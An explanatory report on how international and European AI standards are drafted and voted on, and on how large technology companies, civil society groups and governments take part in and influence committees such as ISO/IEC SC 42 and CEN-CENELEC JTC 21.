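# How AI developers influence international AI standards, and the risk of weak safety requirements

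## How international AI standards are made

An international AI standard is a published document that sets out common terms, methods or requirements for AI systems, or for the organisations that build and use them. Committees of experts write these documents within organisations called standards bodies, and representatives of many countries then vote on the result. Standards are voluntary by default, but laws, contracts and audits can make them very hard to ignore. In the European Union, a company that follows certain standards is legally presumed to have met the law's requirements. Companies supply much of the expertise on the committees, including some whose own products the standards will cover, and critics worry that this will leave the safety requirements weak. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the rules for who may write the text, who may object to it, and how many objectors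 it takes to stop it.

### What counts as a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard in their shared vocabulary, ISO/IEC Guide 2 (2004), as a document based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. Under this definition, a standard provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, for common and repeated use, and is intended to achieve the best possible order in a given context.

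Under this definition, a company's own safety policy is not a standard, even if every competitor copies it, because no recognised body has approved it. The definition also sets no minimum for how demanding a standard must be, so a document that requires very little can qualify, provided that people agreed on it.

Many standards exist to make products work together. A plug fits a socket, and a phone from one maker connects to a router from another, because both makers followed the same document. These standards largely enforce themselves, since a product that departs from them will not connect to others. Standards meant to limit harm, such as those for the insulation on a cable or the tests a company must run before releasing a product, lack this advantage. A maker who ignores them can still sell a working product, at least until someone is hurt.

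According to the recitals to the European Union's Regulation 1025/2012 on standardisation, standards ensure compatibility, "thereby increasing safety and value for consumers" (European Union, 2012). That is reasonable for plugs, but compatibility improves safety less reliably in AI, because a shared vocabulary or data format can work as intended and leave a system just as dangerous as before. The same committees write both compatibility and safety standards, under the same rules.

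### The standards bodies

ISO is an independent, non-governmental organisation in Geneva that dates from 1947 and has members in more than 170 countries, according to iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 1*, a page in an online catalogue of standards. IEC sets standards for electrical and electronic technology. Since computing falls to both, they run a joint technical committee for it, JTC 1. One of its subcommittees, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), writes international AI standards.

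JTC 1 created SC 42 by a resolution at its plenary meeting in Vladivostok (ISO/IEC JTC 1, *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan*, 2024). ISO gives the year as 2017. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the secretariat, and Wael Diab is chair until the end of 2027. SC 42's programme covers foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, and use cases and applications (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The committee also advises other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI in their own fields.

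The committee has grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO counted 6 published standards and 22 under development, with 31 countries participating and 16 observing. iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* later reported 45 published standards. ISO now credits the committee with 59 standards that contribute to the United Nations' development goals, but that figure does not separate published standards from drafts, so 45 is the safer figure for published standards.

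Two other international bodies write AI standards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association in which countries have no votes. Both have a formal liaison with SC 42, as do the European Commission and about two dozen other organisations. Under the Directives of ISO/IEC (2026), the rule book for their technical work, organisations with the fullest kind of liaison can comment, appoint experts and propose new standards, but cannot vote. Only not-for-profit organisations are eligible for this kind, so a commercial AI company cannot hold one in its own name, though an association it belongs to can.

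EU law recognises three European standards bodies: CEN, which covers most fields; CENELEC, which covers electrotechnology; and ETSI, which began in telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC write AI standards together in a joint committee, JTC 21. Its work includes the harmonised standards for the EU AI Act, which are European standards that the Commission has requested to support the law. Unlike in CEN and CENELEC, companies take part in ETSI directly rather than through a national organisation, though ETSI also holds national votes on European standards, according to *How are standards drafted*, a guide by the association Small Business Standards.

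### Countries vote, individuals draft

Countries take part in ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC through national bodies, such as DIN for Germany and ANSI for the United States. The basic rule in joint committees such as SC 42 is that each country has one vote.

A national body can join each committee as a participating or an observing member. A participating member must vote on every formal ballot and contribute to meetings. If it fails to vote and does not answer a reminder satisfactorily within four weeks, it becomes an observer. An observing member receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings. A national body decides what to say and how to vote through a mirror committee, a group in its own country that follows the international committee's work. ISO/IEC make each national body responsible for "taking account of all relevant interests at their national level", and encourage it to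 abstain if there is no national consensus, but largely leave it to decide how to organise this process. A company that wants to influence an international vote has good reason to start with the mirror committee in its own country.

Working groups draft the standards. Participating members and liaison organisations appoint experts to these groups. An expert appointed by a country acts in a personal capacity and does not officially represent that country or have to defend its position, although ISO/IEC recommend that experts stay in close contact with whoever appointed them. This rule gives experts some independence from their national bodies, but it does not address their ties to their employers.

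Working groups decide by consensus, not by vote. Each is led by a convenor, whom the parent committee appoints for terms of up to three years, with no limit on the number of terms. Only registered experts may take part, except for occasional guests, who may attend at most two meetings.

### From proposal to published standard

Since 5 October 2026 ISO and IEC have worked under a single edition of the Directives, in place of a common text with separate supplements, as ISO (2026) announced in a circular that May. Suppose that a national body wants SC 42 to write a standard on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. Under the new edition the document would go through these stages:

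| Stage | Who writes | Who comments or votes | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The proposer | Participating members vote | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair so decides |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group | The same experts, by consensus | No separate limit |
| Committee draft | The working group and secretariat | Participating and observing members comment | 8 weeks, at most 16 |
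| Enquiry draft | The working group and secretariat | All national bodies comment and vote | 12 weeks |
| Final draft | The secretariat, with editors | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC staff correct errors | Nobody | 6 weeks |
| Review | A subgroup or the secretariat recommends | National bodies consult at home; the committee decides | Within 5 years for a first edition |

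The proposal needs a two-thirds majority of the participating members that vote, and a negative vote counts only if the national body gives a reason. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five of those in favour must also commit experts to the work (four in a smaller committee). A proposal with wide support can therefore fail because too few countries have experts to send. The proposer also nominates a project leader and must make every effort to supply a first draft. Supplying the draft is an advantage because the later stages consist mostly of amending it.

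Once the working group's experts agree on a text, it goes to the countries as a committee draft. This is the main round for debating the substance. The committee has to respond to every comment, and if the secretariat wants to move on without a meeting, two participating members who disagree can force one. However, the chair may skip the committee draft. The whole committee used to decide this, as ISO notes, but now the chair does, in cooperation with the secretariat and the leader of the drafting. ISO/IEC warn against skipping the draft where that could compromise consensus or quality, but leave the judgement to the chair. Skipping it removes one of the two rounds in which countries can still change the technical content.

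The other is the enquiry, when every national body may vote, including those that never joined the committee. Members of the public who want a say have to go through their national body. A national body may vote yes, vote no or abstain, but it may not make a yes conditional on changes. A country that finds our imagined testing standard too lax has to either accept the draft and hope that the working group acts on its comments, or vote against the whole text, alongside any countries that find it too strict. If the draft passes without technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passes with changes, it normally becomes a final draft, and countries vote again. Nobody can alter the technical content after that, and the committee keeps any further comments for the next review. A draft that fails the enquiry may be sent back for revision, published as a lesser kind of document called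 a Technical Specification, or abandoned.

A project has 36 months from entering the committee's programme to reach the final vote. This deadline can be extended once on request, by up to 12 months, and ISO and IEC automatically cancel projects that miss it. The two rounds of consultation in that period together take 20 weeks by default, so most of the time is spent drafting and answering comments. If an outside organisation has already written a text that fills a gap in the programme, it can be adopted faster through a separate process.

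Under review rules that ISO will apply from May 2027, the committee sets a stability date for each published document, until which users can expect it to stay the same. Before that date, the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. A first edition gets at most five years. Each confirmation can add up to 12 more, and there is no limit on the number of confirmations. A first edition that is confirmed once could therefore stay unchanged for 17 years, although the committee may reopen it at any time.

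### What consensus means, and what it takes to stop a draft

ISO and IEC define consensus as "general agreement" without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The definition also requires the committee to try to consider everyone's views and to resolve disagreements between them. They add in a note that consensus "need not imply unanimity".

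Almost every term in this definition of consensus leaves room for judgement by the committee's leadership, chiefly the chair. The leadership decides case by case who counts as a concerned interest and whether an objector speaks for an important part of those interests. If the objector does not, the leadership records the objection and carries on. If the objector does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but it need not succeed, and ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is not a veto. Objectors can appeal. If the chair doubts whether there is consensus on a revised committee draft, a two-thirds majority of the participating members who vote may be enough.

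At the enquiry and final draft stages, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

The second condition is often harder to meet than the first. In December 2020, SC 42 had 31 participating and 16 observing members. If all the participating members voted and nobody else did, eight negative votes would stop a draft, because eight is more than a quarter of 31. If all 16 observers also voted in favour, it would take 11 negative votes from participating members to stop the draft, because the share of participating members voting yes would then fall below two-thirds. No single country comes close to having a veto, and a company with allies in one or two mirror committees cannot block a text at the ballot. It has a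 better chance earlier, in the working group, which does not decide by vote.

### How international texts become European standards

European committees usually start from international work. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), they must first establish whether a published international standard would be acceptable in Europe, or whether ISO or IEC could develop the text, with Europe voting on it in parallel. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 provides for this between CEN and ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 between CENELEC and IEC. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international text unchanged or with their own modifications.

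An international standard has more force once CEN or CENELEC adopts it as a European standard. A member of ISO or IEC may adopt an international standard as a national one but does not have to. Members of CEN and CENELEC generally must give each new European standard the status of a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards, normally within six months. While a European standard is being developed, they generally may not publish a competing national standard.

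When no international text is suitable, JTC 21 writes its own, again through working groups of experts who serve in a personal capacity. The draft goes through 12 weeks of public comment and voting, which a member can have extended by four weeks, and then an eight-week formal vote. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus in the same words as ISO/IEC, but the fallback is weaker. If consensus proves impossible and there is doubt, a majority of committee members can send the draft forward, as long as the committee records any sustained opposition.

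Large countries' votes also count for more in Europe than in ISO. In CEN, a standard passes if at least 55% of the votes cast are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of the votes and at least 71% of the weighted votes, with a fixed weight for each country. Neither organisation counts abstentions. A JTC 21 draft follows the rules of whichever organisation leads that piece of work.

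CEN-CENELEC (2023) added a step to votes on standards that the Commission has requested, for decisions launched from 10 July 2023. CEN's *Voting policy* explains that the change follows an amendment to the EU's standardisation regulation. These votes are counted twice, once for all members and once for only the national bodies from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If the EEA members approve a standard, it passes even if the full membership rejects it. If they reject a standard that the full membership approves, it goes to the technical boards that oversee the committees, and if the boards cannot agree, the EEA members decide by weighted vote. The British national body, BSI, can therefore still vote on a harmonised standard for the AI Act, but its vote cannot help to pass or block one against the wishes of the EEA members.

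CEN and CENELEC review European standards at least every five years, except those that adopt an ISO or IEC document. For these, they rely on the international review instead of starting their own, so the review date SC 42 sets for a text effectively applies in Europe too.

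## How AI companies take part in standards committees

Companies have no vote in ISO, IEC, CEN or CENELEC, so they work through employees who sit on mirror committees and in working groups. These employees can draft, comment and, given enough time, take on a committee post. Much of what outsiders know about this process in AI comes from *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standardisation, several anonymously. Its account is strongest where public documents or the European Commission confirm it.

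### Proposing a standard and setting its scope

A company needs a national body or a liaison organisation to propose a new standard on its behalf, which can give the company the advantage of supplying the first draft. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) gives the example of Microsoft, which wanted ISO to adopt its document format, Open XML. Microsoft placed experts on several national committees, which then influenced the discussion at ISO, and the format became an ISO standard.

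Standards bodies can also close this route temporarily. On 30 September 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed all new JTC 21 proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request for AI Act standards. The pause was to last until the working groups had dealt with comments from the public enquiry on those standards, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce for a JTC 21 task group.

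A standard's scope is a short statement of what it covers. A narrow scope keeps a subject out of the text, which is easier than arguing for a weak requirement on it later. ETUC reported that by September 2025, experts had slightly narrowed the scope of a standard on logging, the automatic recording of events in an AI system. A JTC 21 working group had also moved a catalogue of risks from the draft standard on risk management into a separate document. There is no evidence that a company asked for either change, though one that dislikes detailed obligations might welcome both. Committees also rearrange documents for practical reasons. For example, JTC 21 split its standard on trustworthiness because some parts were further along than others.

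### Drafting, convening and chairing

Drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, according to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it straight away, and the closer the standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change. There is little competition to write the text. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

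Each draft also has an editor, who maintains the text. An editor cannot overrule the other experts, but probably has a lot of influence over a long document. JTC 21's draft on risk management drew more than 1,300 comments and its draft on quality management more than 1,100, and few experts can argue over more than a fraction of them. Corporate Europe Observatory looked at seven ISO/IEC standards in JTC 21's programme for which CEN and CENELEC had named an editor. Six of the editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM.

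The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations should manage their AI work, gives some idea of how much influence an editor's company can have. A Microsoft employee edited the standard in SC 42 and later served as JTC 21's editor for the corresponding European item. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large technology companies and the US pushed for JTC 21 to use the standard as the quality management system that the AI Act requires. Other experts objected that it deals with organisations, whereas the Act deals with products. The argument delayed the work by more than a year, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay.

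The companies lost on the main point when the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, partly because it defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. In October 2025 the working group agreed unanimously on a separate European text. JTC 21 did accept a proposal to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary European standard, with 21 countries in favour, none against and five abstaining. Adoption is convenient for companies that already follow the standard, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity with the Act.

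That same month, the people who write drafts gained more influence. To speed up the late standards, the technical board asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of "already active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts before sending them to the full working groups for final comments. It also allowed drafts that pass the enquiry to be published without a formal vote. ETUC reported that some experts raised concerns and that the chair drew up a plan to take account of them. An employer who can pay someone to attend every meeting is more likely to have an expert in such a group than a charity whose expert attends when time allows.

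Convenors judge when a working group has reached consensus, so theirs is perhaps the most useful post for anyone who wants to settle a text before countries vote on it. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory found that SC 42's convenors included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA, and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. In JTC 21, by contrast, Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms, convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, as the European Commission told the European Ombudsman in reply to an inquiry. The association still represents business, but small firms mostly buy AI from large ones, and the two often want different things from a standard.

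The chair has wider powers, which cover the whole of SC 42. *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory's press release for its investigation, identified the chair as a vice-president of Futurewei, Huawei's research and development arm. Two months earlier, ANSI's *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) had said that the United States held the chair. Both can be correct, because Futurewei belongs to the US mirror committee. The Futurewei affiliation dates from January 2025, and the current chair is Wael Diab.

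### Delegations, consultants and hosts

Each country sends a delegation to plenary meetings, led by a head. As of January 2025, Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, UK and Irish delegations to JTC 21. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position agreed by the national committee, but the head can choose how and when to present it. One JTC 21 expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that a head can abstain "in a way that gets everyone else to object", or support a proposal without enthusiasm. Heads also tend to be among the more active members of the national committees that decide these positions.

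A multinational can join the mirror committee in every country where it has a branch, as long as it pays each membership fee, while a small German firm can join only the German one. Shrishak said that if he were a large company, he would send his best people to Germany and France "and then echo everywhere". Another expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make very similar points, and later realised that they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts from different countries who worked for the same company defend each other's comments. Working groups decide by consensus, so a convenor who hears apparently independent support from seven countries may conclude that a point has broad backing, whatever happens in later ballots.

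Consultants make companies' connections to committee members harder to spot. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources alleged that large companies pay consultants to sit on national committees in countries where the companies have no office. In a JTC 21 meeting, the other experts hear a speaker's name and country, and consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly. Commission officials cannot check either, because the list of registered experts they can see gives only the national body that appointed each person. The allegation is therefore plausible, but almost impossible for an outsider to prove or disprove.

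Companies also host and sponsor meetings. Ireland's national body held JTC 21's February 2024 plenary at Microsoft's Dublin office, with Microsoft as co-host. When asked about a conflict of interest, the European Commission replied that the national body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the next plenary, in Bath (*Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025). Amazon sponsored the Turin plenary in November 2024. Hosting does not change the text of any standard. It may earn a company some goodwill, but it seems minor compared with editing or convening.

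### Which companies sit on the committees

Neither SC 42 nor JTC 21 publishes a list of its experts. INCITS, an American standards developer, runs the US mirror committee to SC 42, and the committee's web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, is the best public record for the United States. The committee had 42 participants in April 2024. For Europe, the public record consists of Corporate Europe Observatory's research and the member lists that a few national bodies publish.

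| Company | US mirror committee, April 2024 (INCITS) | JTC 21, January 2025 (Corporate Europe Observatory) | French and British mirror committees, January 2025 (Corporate Europe Observatory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Member | 4 employees, 1 recent employee | Both |
| Amazon | Member, through Amazon Web Services | 2 employees | Both |
| Google | Not listed | At least 1 employee, 2 recent employees | British |
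| Meta | Not listed | None named | British |
| OpenAI | Not listed | None named | None named |
| Anthropic | Not listed | None named | None named |

No public record distinguishes Google DeepMind from Google. Some press coverage, such as Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, said Google had at least three people on JTC 21. That count is correct only if it includes the two who had recently left.

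"None named" is weak evidence that a company was absent, since Corporate Europe Observatory named only some of the companies it found, and some experts do not advertise their role. Even less evidence is available for SC 42's own working groups. The most recent figures Corporate Europe Observatory could find on participation in ISO came from a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants together made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations made up 3%.

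Established technology firms are clearly more involved in standards committees than the newer model developers. IBM had four current employees on JTC 21, and six other members had worked at IBM for a long time. Huawei also had four employees there, the only representatives of any Chinese company, and it sat on the French and British committees as well. These firms have sold hardware, software or cloud services in many countries for years, and their standards staff know the procedures. One participant from a non-profit said that it took nine months just to get access to the documents, while some other participants had been doing this work for twenty years.

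OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear in any of these records. Similarly, Cihon found in 2019 that Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the US committee and that none sat on the British one. By January 2025, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had all joined the British committee, but Google was no longer on the US list. Claims that frontier developers are writing their own rules in these committees can therefore draw on a good deal of evidence about Microsoft, less about Google and Meta, and none about OpenAI or Anthropic.

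Newer AI developers may be starting to take part in standards work through industry associations. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* invited experts to join a new INCITS project on risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI, such as help with cyberattacks or biological threats. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic and Google, publicly backed the project, which is also open to academics, government and civil society. Because INCITS also runs the US mirror committee to SC 42, the United States could later propose the finished text as the first draft of an international standard. Outside the formal committees, OpenAI and Anthropic have contributed tools to a Linux Foundation body that sets rules for AI agents, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI, Anthropic,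 and Block Form Agentic AI Foundation*.

### Two counts of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory had no official list of JTC 21's experts, so it compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other members' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) came from civil society. The other 29 were in none of these categories.

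Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm every name. The Commission told it that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so the search missed at least 57 of them. The count may well include too many consultants, although the group saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online. Consultants sell their knowledge of standards, so they have every reason to advertise a seat on the committee, while civil servants gain little by it.

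Its figures for the national committees are more reliable because they come from lists that the national bodies publish. Corporate interests made up 56% of the French committee, 50% of the British and 58% of the Dutch. Civil society accounted for 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one.

These figures show a large business presence on JTC 21, but more than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and slightly under a quarter worked for American ones. The American firms had about 13 representatives, only 9% of the 143, roughly the same share as civil society. Microsoft's four employees were less than 3%. The case that Microsoft has unusual influence rests on the posts its employees hold and the hours they can put in, more than on their number.

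JTC 21 then ran its own survey. On 14 March 2025, its inclusiveness task group, led by ETUC, sent the experts a questionnaire. According to ETUC, it covered each expert's country, gender, past experience and the interest they represented. The main result, which the European Commission later gave the Ombudsman, was that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But in January 2025, when it had no official figures, the Commission had acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

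JTC 21 circulated the full results in August 2025, but only the experts and others with access to the internal platform can read them. ETUC promised a summary in its next newsletter, but the November edition did not contain one. Without the response rate or the size of each category, it is hard to say how far the result can be relied on.

The two results may differ largely because they classify consultants differently. A self-employed consultant who works for several clients could honestly tick "independents" on the questionnaire, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory would count the same person with the consultancies. If the 29 uncategorised people on its list of 143 all belong to one of the questionnaire's four groups, those groups have 65 members, or 45%. If just seven of the 24 consultants also call themselves independent, the total rises to 72, which is more than half.

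Uneven response rates could have the same effect. Suppose that JTC 21 has 200 experts, 110 from companies and consultancies and 90 from elsewhere. If half of the first group and two-thirds of the second respond, 60 of the 115 respondents, or 52%, will be from outside industry. Such a difference in response rates is quite possible for a questionnaire about inclusiveness, since civil society groups had campaigned on the subject and a company's engineer might see little reason to fill it in.

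Companies and consultancies probably make up about half of JTC 21, though the full results are not public and could change this estimate.

Neither count measures who does the work. If five people write a standard while a hundred others only read the emails, the employers of those five matter far more than the average member's employer.

### The case for company experts

Cihon wrote his paper to persuade AI developers and researchers to take part in standards committees. He argued that market incentives would lead companies to join and write product standards anyway, but that nothing would lead those standards to reduce the risks of advanced AI unless people who cared about the risks joined too. He wrote that success takes technical expertise, money, timely information and knowledge of how the institutions work, and that AI researchers already had the expertise and money.

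He advised developers to build up their own standards expertise or find a partner who has it. He said researchers should join their national mirror committee, which in the United States cost between several hundred and several thousand dollars a year, and then seek appointment to SC 42's working group on trustworthiness. International associations such as the Partnership on AI, a forum that leading AI firms founded, should apply for liaison status. They could also write a standard elsewhere and submit the finished version to JTC 1.

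Cihon also suggested two standards. The first would require researchers to complete a checklist before starting a project, recording exactly what the system should do, how they had made it robust and how they would check it. Later versions could add outside certification and real-time monitoring of large computing resources. The second would set one worldwide method for measuring the capabilities of AI systems, so that governments could base agreements on the results.

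The developers he had in mind were slow to respond. Five years later, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the US committee's list. The list did include the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had funded his paper. The 2026 INCITS project comes closest so far to his first proposal.

Cihon's argument depends on AI developers wanting stricter standards than the other companies taking part. In 2019 that was a reasonable hope, since several of the developers were mainly research organisations. They now sell products that the standards could cover, and a developer that knows more than anyone about testing for dangerous capabilities would also have to pay for the tests. It might still argue for strict tests, particularly if it already runs them and its competitors do not. But Cihon recommends that safety-minded developers place experts on national committees and working groups. Corporate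 Europe Observatory objects to this same tactic, which works equally well for a company that wants the tests to be optional.

The European Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes detailed knowledge that industry has, and that private companies are the main users of those specifications. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude all companies that provide AI systems, along with their expertise.

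This is a good argument for letting companies take part, but a much weaker one for letting them do so anonymously, since experts lose no knowledge by naming an employer or client. On disclosure, the Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that set their own internal rules, and that someone would first have to assess how disclosure would affect their business model.

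## How civil society and governments take part

Consumer groups, trade unions, charities and public authorities can use most of the routes into standards work that companies use, and the EU pays a few of them to take part. None of them has its own vote in ISO, IEC, CEN or CENELEC.

### Which routes carry a vote

| Route | Who can use it | What it allows | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| National mirror committee | Organisations that join through their national body | Help to decide the country's comments and position | Indirect: the national body casts it |
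| Working group | Experts whom a national body or liaison organisation appoints | Draft text and object to it | None: the group works by consensus |
| Liaison with an ISO or IEC committee | Not-for-profit organisations, for the fullest kind | Comment, appoint experts, propose standards | None |
| Recognition under EU Regulation 1025/2012 | ANEC, ETUC, ECOS and SBS | Follow European work with EU funding | None |
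| Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national body | Comment on a nearly finished draft | None for the person commenting |

Joining a national mirror committee is the closest a charity can get to a vote, because the committee decides how its country votes. But in January 2025 civil society held only two of the British committee's 89 seats. Stopping an ISO or IEC draft also takes more than a quarter of the votes, so a charity would have to persuade the committees of several countries.

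The enquiry is the easiest stage to take part in, but it comes late. The European quality management standard for the AI Act was open for comment until 22 January 2026, according to ETUC, and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists from 18 September to 11 December 2025. By then the experts have agreed on a text, and a newcomer has about twelve weeks to understand a document that others may have argued over for years. Since the delayed AI standards can now skip the formal vote, the enquiry may also be the last chance for anyone outside the working group to change them.

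Outsiders see very little before the enquiry because the rules of CEN and CENELEC restrict working documents to the participating bodies. ETUC's newsletter on AI standards, which has about 500 subscribers, reports on progress but refers readers who want details of a particular standard to their national body.

### The four recognised organisations

Regulation 1025/2012 requires the European standards bodies to make room for small firms and for groups that represent society. Its Annex III sets out criteria for European stakeholder organisations, and four organisations meet them. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission described what each does in JTC 21 and gave the average yearly grant each receives for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part:

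| Organisation | Whom it represents | EU funding a year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Follows the work but apparently takes little part in technical discussions |
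| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group and takes part in several working groups |

Together they receive about €4.2 million a year. SBS, which represents businesses, gets the largest share and holds the influential post of convenor. The other three share about €2.6 million. If an experienced specialist costs €100,000 a year, including travel and overheads, ETUC's grant would pay for three or four people to cover every standard that affects workers in any industry.

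The Commission says this funding grew between 2015 and 2023 and, according to its June 2025 evaluation of the regulation, covers most of what the organisations spend on taking part. Corporate Europe Observatory describes civil society as outnumbered and underfunded. Both can be right, because a grant can cover nearly all of a small organisation's costs and still leave it with far too few experts to argue with Microsoft or IBM in every meeting.

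SBS and ETUC often want different things from a standard, but both have an interest in being able to take part in drafting it. In January 2023, JTC 21 set up its inclusiveness task group on their joint initiative. The group meets monthly, with a chair from ETUC and a co-chair from ANEC, and its regular participants include the Commission and a few industry representatives. After surveying the experts in 2025, the group proposed several measures to make the work more inclusive. The proposals and the survey results are on the internal platform.

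### What it costs to take part

Time is probably the largest burden of taking part. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that a European standard takes an average of six years to produce. The Commission wants to cut this to four. A large company can make a project of that length part of an employee's job, but a charity has to find new funding for the salary each time a grant ends.

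Membership fees are smaller, but each covers participation in only one country, and international work adds travel costs. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could attend SC 42's October 2025 plenary in Sydney in person, so they compiled their report from the meeting documents. Such documents record what a committee decided, but they are a poor guide to who objected and which compromises nearly succeeded, which an organisation needs to know before the next meeting.

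Taking part also requires expertise that is hard to buy. Someone who wants a stricter clause on bias has to understand the law, the technology and the drafting rules, and then write a replacement that engineers will accept. The Commission's evaluation lists a lack of awareness and skills among the main difficulties for the four recognised organisations, along with the length and cost of the process and the governance of the standards bodies. The organisations also reported difficulty contributing to international standards, which matters for AI because JTC 21 adopts some of its standards from SC 42, where European recognition and funding rules do not apply.

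Another problem for the four is that they are recognised at European level, while national bodies hold the votes. They told the Commission's evaluators that fragmented participation at national level weakens their impact in Europe. When the EU decided to give national bodies more responsibility, ECIPE (2023), a Brussels think tank that favours open trade, warned of a similar problem for small companies. It said that one European discussion would turn into 30 national debates, one for each EU and EEA country, and that small companies could not contribute to them all, whereas multinationals could afford to. The same reasoning applies to a children's charity or a consumer group.

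National bodies differ in how they treat these groups, and the proposed remedies are modest. SBS (2024) drafted questionnaires on the subject for a workstream of the Commission's High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, which advises on priorities. The questionnaires covered the conditions for access, whether stakeholders can take part effectively, and existing good practice. Recommendations on the European Commission's website include an online collection of good practices, a yearly workshop, and more work by national bodies to raise awareness of standardisation. Raising awareness would do little for an organisation that already knows about the JTC 21 committee but cannot pay anyone to attend.

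### What civil society has contributed

Besides the four recognised organisations, the Commission named three groups as active in the harmonised standards for the AI Act: 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that reviews algorithms for bias and other harms. The term "civil society" fits Equinet only loosely, because its members are public institutions. All three groups have specialist knowledge that an AI company's standards staff may well lack. For example, an equality body handles complaints from people who believe they have suffered discrimination, so it can judge whether a proposed bias test would have caught those cases.

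It is much harder to say which sentences they changed, because the working drafts and the contributions to them are confidential. The CEN-CENELEC code of conduct also commits participants who use information from outside the official minutes not to reveal who said it without that person's consent. These rules hide charities' successes as well as companies'. A funder who asks 5Rights what it has achieved in its years in JTC 21 would have to take much of the answer on trust, which may make it harder for 5Rights to win its next grant.

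On 3 October 2025, ANEC presented a checklist for judging whether an AI standard adequately protects consumers and fundamental rights, and worked through a case from financial services. A volunteer who has only the twelve weeks of an enquiry to review a long draft could use such a checklist to find missing requirements, which are easy to overlook when everyone else is correcting the ones already there.

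When the Commission asked for views in 2025 on simplifying its digital laws, ANEC (2025) also opposed using the late standards as a reason to postpone the AI Act. It argued that harmonised standards are voluntary, so companies can start to meet their legal obligations without them. It blamed the delay partly on the difficulty of the subject, but also on poor management, a lack of understanding of how to draft standards, and "obfuscation". ANEC has first-hand knowledge, with experts in every working group, but it names nobody and gives no examples. If the law waits for the standards, anyone who would rather not have the law benefits when the committee is slow, and consumer groups lose out even when they are getting the wording they want.

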